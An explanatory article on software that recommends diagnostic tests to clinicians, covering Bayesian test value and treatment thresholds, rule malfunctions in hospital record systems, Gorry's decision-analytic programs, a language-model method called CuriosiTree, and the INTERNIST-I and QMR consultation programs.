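# Clinical decision support that recommends diagnostic tests

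## What does it mean for software to recommend a diagnostic test?

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician advice about that patient. The advice may concern treatment, such as the dose of a drug, or diagnostic tests (blood and urine tests, scans, tissue samples and screening examinations). Programs that suggest tests have existed for more than fifty years. The earliest were expert consultation programs, which took a patient's symptoms and findings and returned possible diagnoses. Reminders and alerts inside electronic health records came next, and clinicians now also consult large language models, which can discuss a case in ordinary prose. Almost always, the software can only suggest a test, and a clinician has to order it and the patient has to have it done.

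PenTAG's *Computerised decision support systems in order communication* (2009), the plan for a review of such software for Britain's National Health Service, put the service's laboratory workload at 175 million requests a year. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) found that primary care clinicians in the United States order laboratory tests at slightly under a third of visits, and that they report being unsure about ordering in about 15 percent of the encounters where they are trying to reach a diagnosis.

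### Diagnosis as repeated information gathering

A clinician seldom reaches a diagnosis in one step. The National Academies describe a cycle in which the clinician gathers some information, forms a working diagnosis (usually a list of candidates), and uses that list to decide what to find out next. Suppose a patient complains of tiredness. Anaemia, an underactive thyroid and depression could each explain it. A normal blood count makes anaemia less likely, so a thyroid test becomes the natural next step. The cycle stops when the remaining doubt no longer affects the choice of treatment, well before the diagnosis is certain.

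How far a result should move the list depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whose test comes back positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whose test comes back negative. Pre-test probability is the probability that the patient has the disease before anyone knows the result. Bayes' theorem combines them:

probability of disease after a positive result = (sensitivity × pre-test probability) ÷ [(sensitivity × pre-test probability) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − pre-test probability)]

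The National Academies give the example of a mammogram with 90 percent sensitivity and 93 percent specificity, used in a group of women of whom 0.8 percent have breast cancer. Among 1,000 such women, 8 have cancer, and the test finds about 7 of them. Of the 992 without cancer, about 69 also test positive. So about 76 women test positive, and only 7 of them, or 9 percent, have cancer. When researchers gave a very similar problem to practising physicians with an average of 14 years' experience, the answers ranged from 1 to 90 percent, and very few were right.

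For women with a pre-test probability of 10 percent, a positive result on the same mammogram means a 59 percent probability of cancer instead of 9 percent. Good advice about testing therefore has to draw on facts about the patient. More testing is not automatically better, because a false positive can lead to further tests and unnecessary treatment, and some tests, such as an invasive biopsy, carry risks of their own. This balance is formally called the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after a test result instead of before it, minus the test's cost and harm.

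### From the record to the result

Amiodarone is a drug for irregular heart rhythm that commonly leaves the thyroid underactive and occasionally makes it overactive. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore wants every patient on the drug to have a yearly blood test of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes the rule that the hospital's software used. The software suggested ordering a TSH test if a patient had been on amiodarone for at least a year and had no TSH result on record from the past year. This is about as simple as a recommendation can be, but a good deal still has to happen before it leads to a test result.

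Software that recommends a test first has to read the patient's record correctly. One hospital had a rule that recommended a test for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009 the hospital's internal code for the drug changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which kept looking for 40. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their reminders still appeared. The rule missed only patients who started the drug after the change, and because it applied only after a year on the drug, no reminders were missed at first. A researcher discovered the fault by luck in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration of the system. Wright and colleagues estimate that the reminder should have appeared 33,293 times over that period and failed to appear 9,774 of those times.

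A rule's own logic can also be faulty. At the same hospital, a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead stopped appearing for 850 days after someone, apparently by mistake, added conditions about sex and smoking status and left the values blank. Unnecessary reminders are easier to notice. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms and Pap smears, and users complained immediately. In a survey by the same researchers, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers (the physicians responsible for a hospital's clinical software) reported at least one malfunction. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are nationally, but it does show that they happen outside Boston.

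The right person then has to notice the message in time. *Approaches to developing and implementing a molecular diagnostics stewardship program*, a 2024 report from a subcommittee of the American Society for Microbiology, describes two ways this can fail. An alert that fires only when the specimen reaches the laboratory comes too late to influence the order. An alert shown to a nurse entering a doctor's orders does not reach the person who made the decision. Clinicians who see many messages may also start ignoring them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

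A clinician who notices the recommendation may still not order the test, and some reasons are much better than others. The patient may be dying and have no use for the result. Another hospital may have done the test last month. Or the clinician may mean to order it later and forget. These cases can look identical in the software's log because none of them ends with an order.

A clinician who accepts the recommendation then has to order the test. Clinicians order tests, scans and drugs through electronic order entry, which is part of the health record system. The National Academies identify test selection and ordering as a key point of vulnerability, because the number and variety of tests make it hard for a non-specialist to pick the correct one.

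Once a test is ordered, the patient still has to complete it. *Test Ordering and Completion During Virtual vs In-Person Annual Visits* (Ganguli, Daley and colleagues, 2026) followed the orders from 22,547 yearly check-ups in a large New England health system for 11 months. After in-person check-ups, patients completed 93.7 percent of laboratory tests, which they could usually have on the spot, but only 63.0 percent of tests that needed a separate appointment. The latter were mammograms (84.1 percent completed) and colorectal cancer screening (44.2 percent). Laboratory completion was about 16 percent lower, in relative terms, after video check-ups. Distance from the laboratory may not explain all of that difference, because patients who choose video visits may be less inclined to follow through anyway. *Completion of Recommended Tests and Referrals in Telehealth vs In-Person Visits* (Zhong,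 Amat and colleagues, 2023) found a similar shortfall in heart testing. Of the cardiac stress tests ordered at in-person visits, patients completed 63.2 percent within 45 days.

Finally, the result has to reach the clinician, who has to understand it. Laboratory specialists divide the path from choosing a test to acting on its result into nine steps. The National Academies note that errors can occur throughout, but that the chemical or microscopic analysis itself contributes few of them. Staff can mislabel a sample or send a report late, and the clinician can misread the result or read it correctly but fail to act on it.

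A recommendation produces a result only if a clinician orders the test and the patient completes it, so losses at the two steps compound. If clinicians ordered half of the recommended tests and patients completed 63 percent of those orders, 100 recommendations would produce about 32 results.

Most research on this sequence counts what the clinician does. Adherence is the share of recommendations that the clinician carries out. An override is a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert or proceed against its advice. The two rates may not add up to 100 percent, because a clinician who never looks at a recommendation has neither followed nor overridden it. Adherence also depends on whether researchers count reminders or patients. The Boston software regenerated its reminders whenever a new user opened the patient's chart, so one overdue test could produce several reminders in a single visit.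 If a clinician ordered the test at the third reminder, adherence would be one in three counted by reminder and one in one counted by patient.

### The forms and aims of the advice

The thyroid message is a reminder, meaning a message that a recommended action is due or missing. Reminders are often very short. *Patient-specific computer-based decision support in primary healthcare* (2014) reports a trial in which one reminder read "Type 2 diabetes—time for nephropathy screening" (nephropathy is kidney damage). Clinicians who moved the cursor over it saw the reasoning: the patient had diabetes, the record showed no such screening in the past year, and the recommended interval was one year.

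A clinician has to seek out a consultation program and enter the patient's symptoms, signs and laboratory values. The program then returns a list of possible diagnoses, sometimes with further tests that would help to distinguish between them. *Beyond the threshold*, a 2013 review, counts such programs among the earliest forms of decision support and suggests that clinicians rarely use them partly because entering the data is laborious.

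An interruptive alert appears on screen, and the clinician must deal with it before continuing work. An alert the clinician can dismiss is a soft stop, while a hard stop blocks the order unless someone else approves it. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support System Functionality by Leveraging Specific Human-Computer Interaction Elements*, a 2025 review, recommends that designers distinguish alerts, which demand immediate attention, from reminders, which persist so that a task is not forgotten. In practice, people use the terms more loosely, and Wright and colleagues use both for the amiodarone message.

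Software can also recommend a test without a message, by including it in an order set. An order set is a prepared list of tests or treatments for a given complaint or condition, from which the clinician selects. For example, *Optimizing Primary Care Tools for Incontinence MAnagement (OPTIMA)* (2026) describes a trial in which the order set for urinary incontinence includes the urine test that guidelines call for.

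When a clinician orders a scan and gives the reason, the software often returns a rating of how appropriate the scan is for that reason, taken from a guideline or a panel of experts. The American College of Radiology publishes appropriateness criteria of this kind. The National Academies observe that clinicians often do not follow them, and that the college has proposed decision support during ordering to address this.

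A background checker, by contrast, runs without anyone opening a chart or starting an order. It examines new data as they arrive, so a newly stored prescription or laboratory value can trigger a rule. It sends a message only if it finds something, and the message may go by e-mail, by pager or into the record.

At the far end of this range, the software limits what clinicians can order rather than only advising them. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, a 2020 review, had to add the category "restriction of choice" to an existing classification to cover hospitals that had removed a test from the ordering menu.

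A recommendation has one of three aims. The first is to add a missing test, as the thyroid reminder does. The second is to drop an unneeded one, for instance by pointing out that the patient had the same test yesterday. The third is to replace a test with one that answers the question better, such as a different kind of scan. PenTAG lists all three among the possible benefits of decision support in test ordering, along with "corollary" orders, which are tests a clinician should consider because of something else just ordered.

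The same clinics can test both too little and too much. Ganguli and colleagues classified tests at yearly check-ups as high-value if guidelines recommend them for the patient, or low-value if they offer minimal benefit. At in-person visits, clinicians ordered the high-value tests 54.8 percent of the time when they applied, and the low-value tests 27.8 percent of the time. A program that only added tests would address undertesting but might worsen overtesting.

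Advice to add a test succeeds only if the clinician orders it, the patient attends and someone acts on the result, whereas advice to drop a test succeeds as soon as the clinician cancels the order. A 40 percent adherence rate therefore means something different in each case, and the two rates do not belong in one average.

### Advisers and agents

The same division of labour is in dispute in artificial intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished a "tool", which calculates the best action and displays it to a user, from an "agent", which also carries it out. He expected tools to be extremely useful and much safer. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools, both because waiting for a human is slow and because an agent can learn more by seeking data on the cases it is least sure of, while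 a tool is limited to the data it already has. Software that recommends tests is close to Karnofsky's tool, since it can identify the missing thyroid result but cannot obtain it. The parallel is limited because much of Gwern's evidence concerns systems that improve by learning from the data they collect, and a fixed reminder rule does not improve. But medicine has measurements that the argument lacks of how often people carry out the tests that software recommends, how often they are right to refuse, and whether patients are better off as a result.

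## How does a program work out which test is worth doing?

In decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, a diagnostic test is worth doing if its result could change the treatment for the better, and if the average improvement outweighs the money, time and harm involved in testing. In the 1960s and early 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote programs that made this calculation for each patient. Most software that recommends tests today uses much simpler methods, although researchers have recently applied a version of the calculation to large language models.

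### The value of a single test

Suppose that treating a patient who has a certain disease gains 50 units of benefit, while treating a patient who does not have it loses 10 units through side effects and expense. Leaving a patient untreated counts as zero. If the probability of disease is p, the average gain from treatment is

(50 × p) − (10 × (1 − p))

The expected gain from treating is above zero when p, the probability of disease, is greater than 10/60, or 16.7 percent. Treating is better than not treating above this probability, which is called the treatment threshold. In general, the threshold equals the loss from treating a well patient divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from treating a sick one. A safe treatment for a deadly disease has a low threshold, so a clinician should give it on slight suspicion.

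If 100 patients each have a pre-test probability of 20 percent, the best policy without a test is to treat them all, because 20 percent is above the threshold. The 20 sick patients gain 1,000 units in total and the 80 well patients lose 800, for a net gain of 2 units per patient. With a test that has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, the clinician treats only the patients who test positive. The 18 sick patients in this group gain 900 units and the 8 well patients lose 80, for a net gain of 8.2 units per patient. Testing first is therefore worth 6.2 units per patient before subtracting the test's own cost. It leaves two sick patients untreated, which loses 100 units, but saves 720 by sparing 72 well patients a needless treatment.

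The same test is worth nothing to a patient with a pre-test probability of 2 percent. By Bayes' theorem, a positive result raises the probability of disease only to 15.5 percent, which is still below the treatment threshold. The clinician should withhold treatment whatever the result, so even a free test would not help. The test is also worth nothing at a pre-test probability of 80 percent, because a negative result lowers the probability only to 30.8 percent, which is still above the threshold, and the clinician should treat anyway.

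| Pre-test probability | After a positive result | After a negative result | Best choice without the test | Worth of the test before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.5% | 0.2% | Do not treat | 0 |
| 10% | 50.0% | 1.2% | Do not treat | 3.6 |
| 20% | 69.2% | 2.7% | Treat | 6.2 |
| 50% | 90.0% | 10.0% | Treat | 2.0 |
| 80% | 97.3% | 30.8% | Treat | 0 |

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer put this reasoning into general form in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two probabilities that bracket the treatment threshold. Below the testing threshold, the clinician should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the clinician should treat without testing. Only between them is the test worth doing. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the formulas, in which B is the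 gain from treating a sick patient, L is the loss from treating a well one, and C is the cost and harm of the test:

testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × L + C] ÷ [(1 − specificity) × L + sensitivity × B]

test-treatment threshold = [specificity × L − C] ÷ [specificity × L + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

In the example, a free test is worth doing when the probability of disease is between 2.2 and 64.3 percent. If the test costs 1 unit, the range narrows to between 4.3 and 57.1 percent. The test is worth most at the treatment threshold, where treating and not treating have the same expected value.

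These formulas assume that a result is either positive or negative. But many tests return a number, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as positive. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the threshold model recommends too little testing, because the best cut-off changes with the pre-test probability. Suppose a stricter cut-off gives the same test 60 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity. For the patient with a 2 percent pre-test probability, a positive result would mean a 38 percent probability of disease. That is enough to justify treatment, so the test would be worth 0.4 units instead of nothing.

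### Gorry's programs

Anthony Gorry wrote a program for choosing tests as his doctoral project at MIT, then published it with Octo Barnett, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (1968). The program has three parts. The first stores medical knowledge, mainly the probability of each disease and the probability of each sign or symptom in patients with that disease. The second uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of every disease from the patient's findings. The third selects the next test.

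To evaluate a test, the program calculates the probability of each possible result. For each one, it updates the disease probabilities as if that result had arrived, then works out the expected loss from the best decision available. It averages these losses, weighting each by the probability of its result, and adds the cost of the test. The program recommends the test with the lowest total, provided that total is lower than the expected loss from deciding immediately. The doctor enters the result and the program repeats the calculation. When no test meets this condition, the program stops and gives a diagnosis.

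The losses let the program account for how serious a mistake would be. Borst's later commentary, also titled *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (1999), gives the example of a loss of 1,000,000 units for calling a malignant tumour benign and 100,000 for the opposite error. Someone has to supply these numbers, and Gorry conceded in *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1967) that it was unclear whether they should reflect the preferences of the patient, the doctor or society.

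Gorry tried the program on nine real patients who had been investigated for congenital heart disease, with 35 possible diagnoses. The program started with the results of seven simple tests and requested an average of 5.8 more, whereas obtaining every finding would have taken 33 tests. In all nine cases, its leading diagnosis was the same as when it had every finding. This is good evidence that the program could skip uninformative tests, but much weaker evidence that it could diagnose heart disease, because its leading diagnosis matched the patient's definitive diagnosis in only three cases. In the results Gorry and Barnett published, Borst found that the program gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 69 percent for diseases with more than ten cases, but only 26 percent for the others. Borst suggests that the program may have had better information about common diseases, though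 chance could also explain the difference.

Gorry (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project*, acknowledged another weakness of the heart disease trial. The tests were so cheap that their number and order hardly mattered. He and his colleagues therefore turned to acute renal failure, a sudden loss of kidney function, where some tests can injure the patient and the wrong treatment can kill.

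*Simple Probabilistic Reasoning*, a set of course slides from the Harvard-MIT Division of Health Sciences and Technology, describes the version of the kidney program that Gorry and colleagues published in 1973. It covered 14 diseases, 27 questions about the patient, 3 invasive tests and 8 treatments. The program started with a 40 percent probability of functional renal failure, in which the kidneys are sound but receive too little blood, and a 10 percent probability of a urinary tract obstruction. In a sample session, the information that the patient was over 70 raised these probabilities to 58 and 22 percent.

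The program scored an improved patient at 5,000 units, an unchanged one at −2,500 and a worse one at −5,000. A treatment's value therefore depended on the disease. Steroids were worth 1,500 units on average to a patient with acute tubular necrosis (damage to the kidney's tubules), but −3,625 to one with functional renal failure.

Arteriography, an X-ray of the kidney's arteries taken through a catheter, had a cost of 500 or 800 units, depending on the disease. At the starting probabilities, it would reveal a clot in about 13 of every 1,000 patients. Even if finding a clot always turned the worst outcome into the best, the average gain per patient tested would be about 130 units, far less than the cost. The test could become worthwhile only after answers to the program's questions had greatly raised the estimated probability of a clot.

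The probabilities and scores came from a kidney specialist. To get the scores, the researchers asked the specialist to make a series of hypothetical choices between a certain outcome and a lottery with a stated chance of something better or worse. Such choices show how much a person prefers one outcome to another, which lets researchers place outcomes as different as pain, expense and death on one scale.

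Norman Betaque and Gorry reported in *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem* (1971) that the program duplicated expert clinicians' decisions in about 90 percent of cases. The researchers also loaded the program with the judgements of each of two experts in turn. According to Gorry, the program's decisions matched those of the expert whose judgements it was using more closely than the other expert's decisions did. These results measure agreement with specialists, not benefit to patients. If an expert misjudged the danger of a test, the program would reproduce the mistake.

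Gorry himself thought that the evaluations were strongly biased in the program's favour, because they involved few diseases, each with a rigid definition. He also described a patient with acute glomerulonephritis, an inflammation of the kidney's filters, and severe high blood pressure, which is unusual in that disease. The program identified the disease and chose the same treatment for it as the doctors, but only the doctors also treated the blood pressure. The program also had trouble with blood in the urine, which is an important sign of kidney disease but means little in a patient with a urinary catheter, because the catheter itself usually causes bleeding. Gorry could have corrected each of these faults, but he doubted that the corrections would ever end.

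An accurate model can need a very large number of probabilities. The kidney program limited the number by assuming that each patient had exactly one disease, and that findings were independent of one another once the disease was known. Without the assumption of independence, a program with only 27 yes-or-no questions would need probabilities for about 134 million combinations of answers for each disease. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, recall that researchers in the 1970s considered it impractical to account for all the dependencies among findings, though the assumption of independence was clearly wrong. In the 1980s, belief networks made it possible to include dependencies with far fewer probabilities, using diagrams that link only the diseases and findings that directly affect one another.

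### One test at a time

The heart disease program evaluated each test as if the doctor would diagnose the patient right after seeing its result. Computer scientists call this one-step or "myopic" selection. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) describes it as repeatedly checking whether one more measurement is worthwhile before making a diagnosis. The method is inconsistent because it treats each test as the last and then often recommends another.

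A one-step program can also overlook tests that are useful only in combination. In the earlier example, one test was worth nothing to a patient with a 2 percent probability of disease. Suppose a second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. The clinician orders it only if the first test is positive, and treats only if both are positive. The first positive result raises the probability of disease from 2 to 15.5 percent, and the second raises it to 62.3 percent, well above the treatment threshold. This plan is worth 0.71 units per patient before costs. If each test costs 0.5 units, the average cost is 0.56 units, because only 11.6 percent of patients need both tests. The plan therefore gains 0.15 units per patient, but a one-step program would miss it because it would reject each test separately.

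Böttcher and Felder show that reversing the order of two tests can change the expected cost but not the value of their combined information. If treatment requires two positive results, it helps to begin with a test that is cheap, safe and seldom positive, because fewer patients will then need the second test.

A similar failure appeared in Gorry's own experiments. He simulated seven patients with bone tumours and assigned a much larger loss to missing one type of tumour than to missing the others. In all seven cases, the program settled on that type after relatively few tests, once when its probability was 8 percent and another tumour's was 91 percent. Acting on an unlikely but dangerous diagnosis can be sensible, but Gorry attributed the early stopping to the fact that no single test would have reduced the expected loss by much, and the program did not consider sequences of tests that might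 have resolved the question.

The obvious remedy is to look further ahead, but the amount of calculation grows extremely quickly. With n tests that each have two possible results, the number of situations that a program must consider after k tests is

2^k × n! ÷ (n − k)!

where n! means n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) and so on down to 1. For ten tests, Gorry calculated 20 situations after one test, 5,760 after three and 967,680 after five. In each situation, the program also has to update the probability of every disease. The Harvard-MIT slides estimate that the kidney program's 38 possible actions could form about 10^60 sequences. Allowing each action only once, and requiring questions to come before tests and tests before treatments, still leaves about 10^30.

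Faster computers help only a little with this kind of growth, and better algorithms may not help enough. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that even for some fairly simple networks of probabilities, choosing the best set of observations belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete ones. They also found an efficient exact method for variables that form a chain, such as repeated measurements of one quantity over time. One-step selection is fast, but in general it isn't guaranteed to come close to the best choice.

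Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) proposed a compromise in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, first presented in 1991. If any single test is worth its cost, their program recommends the best one. Otherwise, it ranks the tests by their individual value and evaluates the top two together, then the top three, and so on. When a group is worth its total cost, the program recommends the first test in the ranking and starts again once the result is known. With n tests, it examines at most n groups instead of every possible sequence. This would find the useful pair in the example above, but it can miss a good combination of tests that do not rank near the top.

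It is uncertain how much one-step selection loses in practice. Heckerman and colleagues found little research on the question, but cite a 1968 study in which Gorry concluded that looking only one step ahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the heart disease program. The loss is probably small when most tests are informative by themselves, and likely larger when a diagnosis depends on several weak or expensive tests.

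### Simpler methods that replaced the calculation

By 1972, Gorry had started work on a different kind of program, which accepted if-then statements directly from experts. He had spent several months studying how two kidney specialists reasoned, and found that they relied on many remembered patterns, in which one finding without another suggested a diagnosis to try first. He concluded that decision analysis was useful for small, well-defined choices but could not be the only basis of a program for general clinical use.

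If-then rules later became the usual basis for test recommendations in electronic health records. The Boston reminder about thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone is typical. People have already judged that the test is worthwhile for patients on the drug, so the software only has to find the patients who meet the conditions, without calculating any probabilities.

Simple rule-based systems are cheap, quick and easy to explain to a clinician. Borst observes that doctors readily accepted them when hospitals built them into existing records. By contrast, Szolovits and Pauker thought that explicitly calculating risks and benefits was often too cumbersome for practising physicians, who usually had to type in their patients' data by hand.

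A rule treats everyone who meets its conditions alike. If a rule recommended the test in the worked example for every patient with a certain complaint, it would be right for the patient at 20 percent and wrong for the patients at 2 and 80 percent. Whoever writes the rule can add conditions about age, symptoms or earlier results to separate these patients. But someone then has to maintain each condition, and the amiodarone rule failed for years because of one outdated drug code.

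A guideline order set is even less tailored to the individual patient, because a committee decides in advance which tests to list for a complaint such as chest pain. The list can remind a clinician to order a standard test, but it can't calculate whether the next result would change this patient's treatment, so the clinician has to judge that.

Developers can also train a statistical model on many thousands of a hospital's past records, from which it learns to predict the tests clinicians order based on a patient's details. For a new patient, it suggests the tests that clinicians most often ordered for similar patients. Nobody has to write rules or assign a score to each outcome, and the suggestions can cover uncommon situations for which no guideline exists. The model can help when a clinician has forgotten a test that most colleagues would order.

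However, the model estimates the probability that a clinician would order the test, which may be very different from the test's value. Suppose that clinicians habitually order one test for 90 percent of patients with a complaint, although it never changes their treatment, but order another for only 10 percent, although it would improve treatment for half. The model will rank the useless test first, and will score well for doing so if its developers judge it by how well it matches real orders. At the yearly check-ups that Ganguli and colleagues studied, clinicians often left out high-value tests and ordered low-value ones. A model trained on those records would learn to do the same.

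Training the model to predict which tests will give useful results, instead of which tests clinicians will order, is difficult because hospital records contain results only for the patients clinicians chose to test. If they tested mainly patients who looked ill, the records cannot directly show what the test would have found in the others. Even a reliable prediction of a positive result is not enough, because a positive result is useful only if it leads to better care.

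### Expected information gain in language models

With a large language model, a program can return to case-by-case calculation without first building a table of probabilities. *The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, CuriosiTree. The language model lists the most likely diagnoses based on what is known about a patient and gives each one a probability. It also proposes possible actions, such as asking a question or ordering a laboratory test. For each action, it simulates possible results and estimates how the probabilities would change.

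CuriosiTree then scores each action by its expected information gain minus a multiple of its cost. Information gain is the reduction in entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possible diagnoses. Two equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 0.08 bits for a split of 99 to 1 percent. The method takes the action with the best score, updates the probabilities and repeats. It gives a diagnosis when one becomes probable enough, or stops without one if it runs out of budget first. Like Gorry's heart disease program, it looks only one step ahead.

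In a simulation of clinical diagnosis, Cooper and colleagues found that CuriosiTree was better than the alternatives they tried at choosing sequences of actions that led to accurate diagnoses. It depends on the language model's own estimates, which can be poor. For instance, the model's simulations of a patient's possible answers varied too little, so the researchers simulated answers separately for each of the leading diagnoses.

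A more basic limitation is that information gain measures how much a test reduces uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty matters for treatment. In the worked example, testing the patient with a 2 percent probability of disease removes about a third of the entropy on average, yet no result would change what the clinician should do. Gorry described a similar case in 1967, in which a doctor knows that a patient has one of three viruses and would treat them all the same way. If the three are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits, and a program that chooses tests by information gain would keep ordering tests to distinguish them as long as the tests were cheap enough. Gorry's calculation would recommend no further tests, because identifying the virus would not change the treatment.

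## Why did the early diagnostic consultation programs stay out of routine care?

From the 1970s, several research groups built programs to advise on difficult cases as a specialist would. The physician described the patient, and the program prompted the physician for further findings, often including test results, until it could offer a diagnosis or a treatment. The most ambitious programs performed nearly as well as hospital doctors on hard cases, yet few physicians used any of the programs in everyday practice. The best-supported explanation is that a consultation took a lot of work and improved the physician's own diagnosis only modestly.

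### How INTERNIST-I chose its questions

Jack Myers, a physician nationally known for solving difficult cases, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, began INTERNIST-I at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s. They wanted it to cover all of internal medicine, including patients with several diseases at once. They abandoned their first approach after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, according to *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010). Randolph Miller, who had joined them as a medical student in 1973, helped build the simpler version that followed. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that the program contained more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, the product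 of 15 person-years of work.

Gorry's programs calculated the probability of each disease. INTERNIST-I gave each disease a score instead, using three kinds of number that physicians had assigned after reading the medical literature. Evoking strength represents how strongly a finding suggests a particular disease. Frequency represents how often patients with the disease have the finding. Import represents how much a finding needs explaining in any patient, whatever the disease. The program converted these numbers into points:

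| Number assigned | Finding present and explained by the disease (evoking strength) | Finding expected in the disease but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not explained by the disease (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | not used | not used |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has a history of alcoholism, a tender liver area, spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin, and jaundice. The first three findings each add 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis. Jaundice adds only 4, because other diseases cause most cases of it. The score drops by 15 if the patient has no fever, because most people with alcoholic hepatitis have one. An unexplained finding with an import of 3 subtracts another 10, leaving a total of 9. The program also gave a bonus to any disease linked to one it had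 already diagnosed.

INTERNIST-I then separated rival diseases from those that might exist together. It treated two diseases as rivals if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. For instance, if one liver disease explains a patient's jaundice and fever and another explains only the jaundice, the two are rivals. If the patient also has painful knees, which a joint disease explains but neither liver disease does, the patient may well have both a liver disease and a joint disease.

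The program accepted the leading disease if it had no rivals or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. If the lead was 46 to 89 points, the program tried to confirm the disease by asking about findings highly specific to it. If five or more diseases were within 45 points of the leader, it asked about findings that patients with those diseases usually have, since a few negative answers could rule out several of them. If two to four diseases were that close, it asked the questions most likely to widen the gaps between their scores.

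INTERNIST-I used a test's cost and danger only to decide the order of its questions. It first asked all the useful questions about the patient's history, then those about the physical examination, and then those about laboratory tests, which it divided into routine tests and two grades of more expensive or invasive ones. A liver biopsy might be the best way to distinguish two liver diseases, but the program would first try to distinguish them without one. Unlike Gorry's programs, it did not weigh a test's harm against the expected gain from better treatment, so it could ask for a costly test that would not change the treatment.

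Miller and colleagues published a sample consultation about a woman with jaundice and an enlarged liver. The user entered 50 present and 15 absent findings in the program's own vocabulary. INTERNIST-I narrowed the problem to chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis, a disease of the bile ducts. It asked for the blood cholesterol level, which is often high in biliary cirrhosis, but the published case did not include it. It then asked about fatty deposits in the skin and abnormal red blood cells, and after several negative answers it settled on hepatitis. Later it asked about the patient's spinal fluid. Nobody had performed a lumbar puncture, so the program relaxed its 90-point rule and diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver disease.

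### Performance on published cases

The Pittsburgh group tested INTERNIST-I on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses, confirmed by pathologists or by general agreement. INTERNIST-I put the correct diagnosis first for 25 of them, compared with 28 for the hospital's clinicians and 35 for the experts who discussed the cases in the journal. It named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, fewer than the 13 named by each group of doctors.

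These figures somewhat overstate how well the program would have done on unselected patients. The researchers reviewed 42 cases but used only the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base, which covered an estimated 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. The program could not diagnose a disease it had no profile for. Miller and colleagues themselves judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

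The program's most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case, it attributed low blood potassium to hepatic encephalopathy. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. But once it had attributed a finding to a disease, it did not investigate that finding further.

The evaluation provides little evidence about whether INTERNIST-I chose tests well. The program could request any result, but the researchers could supply only what the journal had printed, which was limited to information the hospital's doctors had already decided to collect.

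### The "Greek Oracle" and the redesign

A consultation with INTERNIST-I took 60 to 90 minutes. The user had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, type it in and wait while the program worked through it. Running a case directly also required an account on a research computer at Stanford University, which was available only with support from a federal grant.

Miller and his colleague Fred Masarie came to think that the program's basic conception was also at fault. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they argued that early developers' overambitious model of diagnostic support had contributed to the lack of acceptance. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the physician hands over the data, answers the program's questions and waits for its diagnosis. Shortliffe agreed with the criticism in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991). By his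 account, Miller and Masarie objected that the model wasted physicians' special skill at observation and gave them too little control over how they used the program's knowledge. Miller later said that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case.

Miller and his colleagues therefore redesigned INTERNIST-I as Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which kept the knowledge base but ran on a personal computer. At its simplest, QMR was an electronic textbook in which a physician could look up which findings best confirmed a suspicion of lupus, or which diseases resembled gout. QMR could also combine a few findings. Given a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, it produced 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. Physicians who wanted a full consultation in the style of INTERNIST-I could still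 run one.

The redesign also changed how the software recommended tests. A physician could propose a diagnosis, and QMR would compare it with the patient's findings and list which unchecked findings would be good to check next to help confirm it. A physician could also enter a known disease and get a list of findings useful in screening for its complications. For diabetes, the list included protein in the urine, a sign of kidney damage. In both cases, the physician chose the question and decided which of the suggested tests to order.

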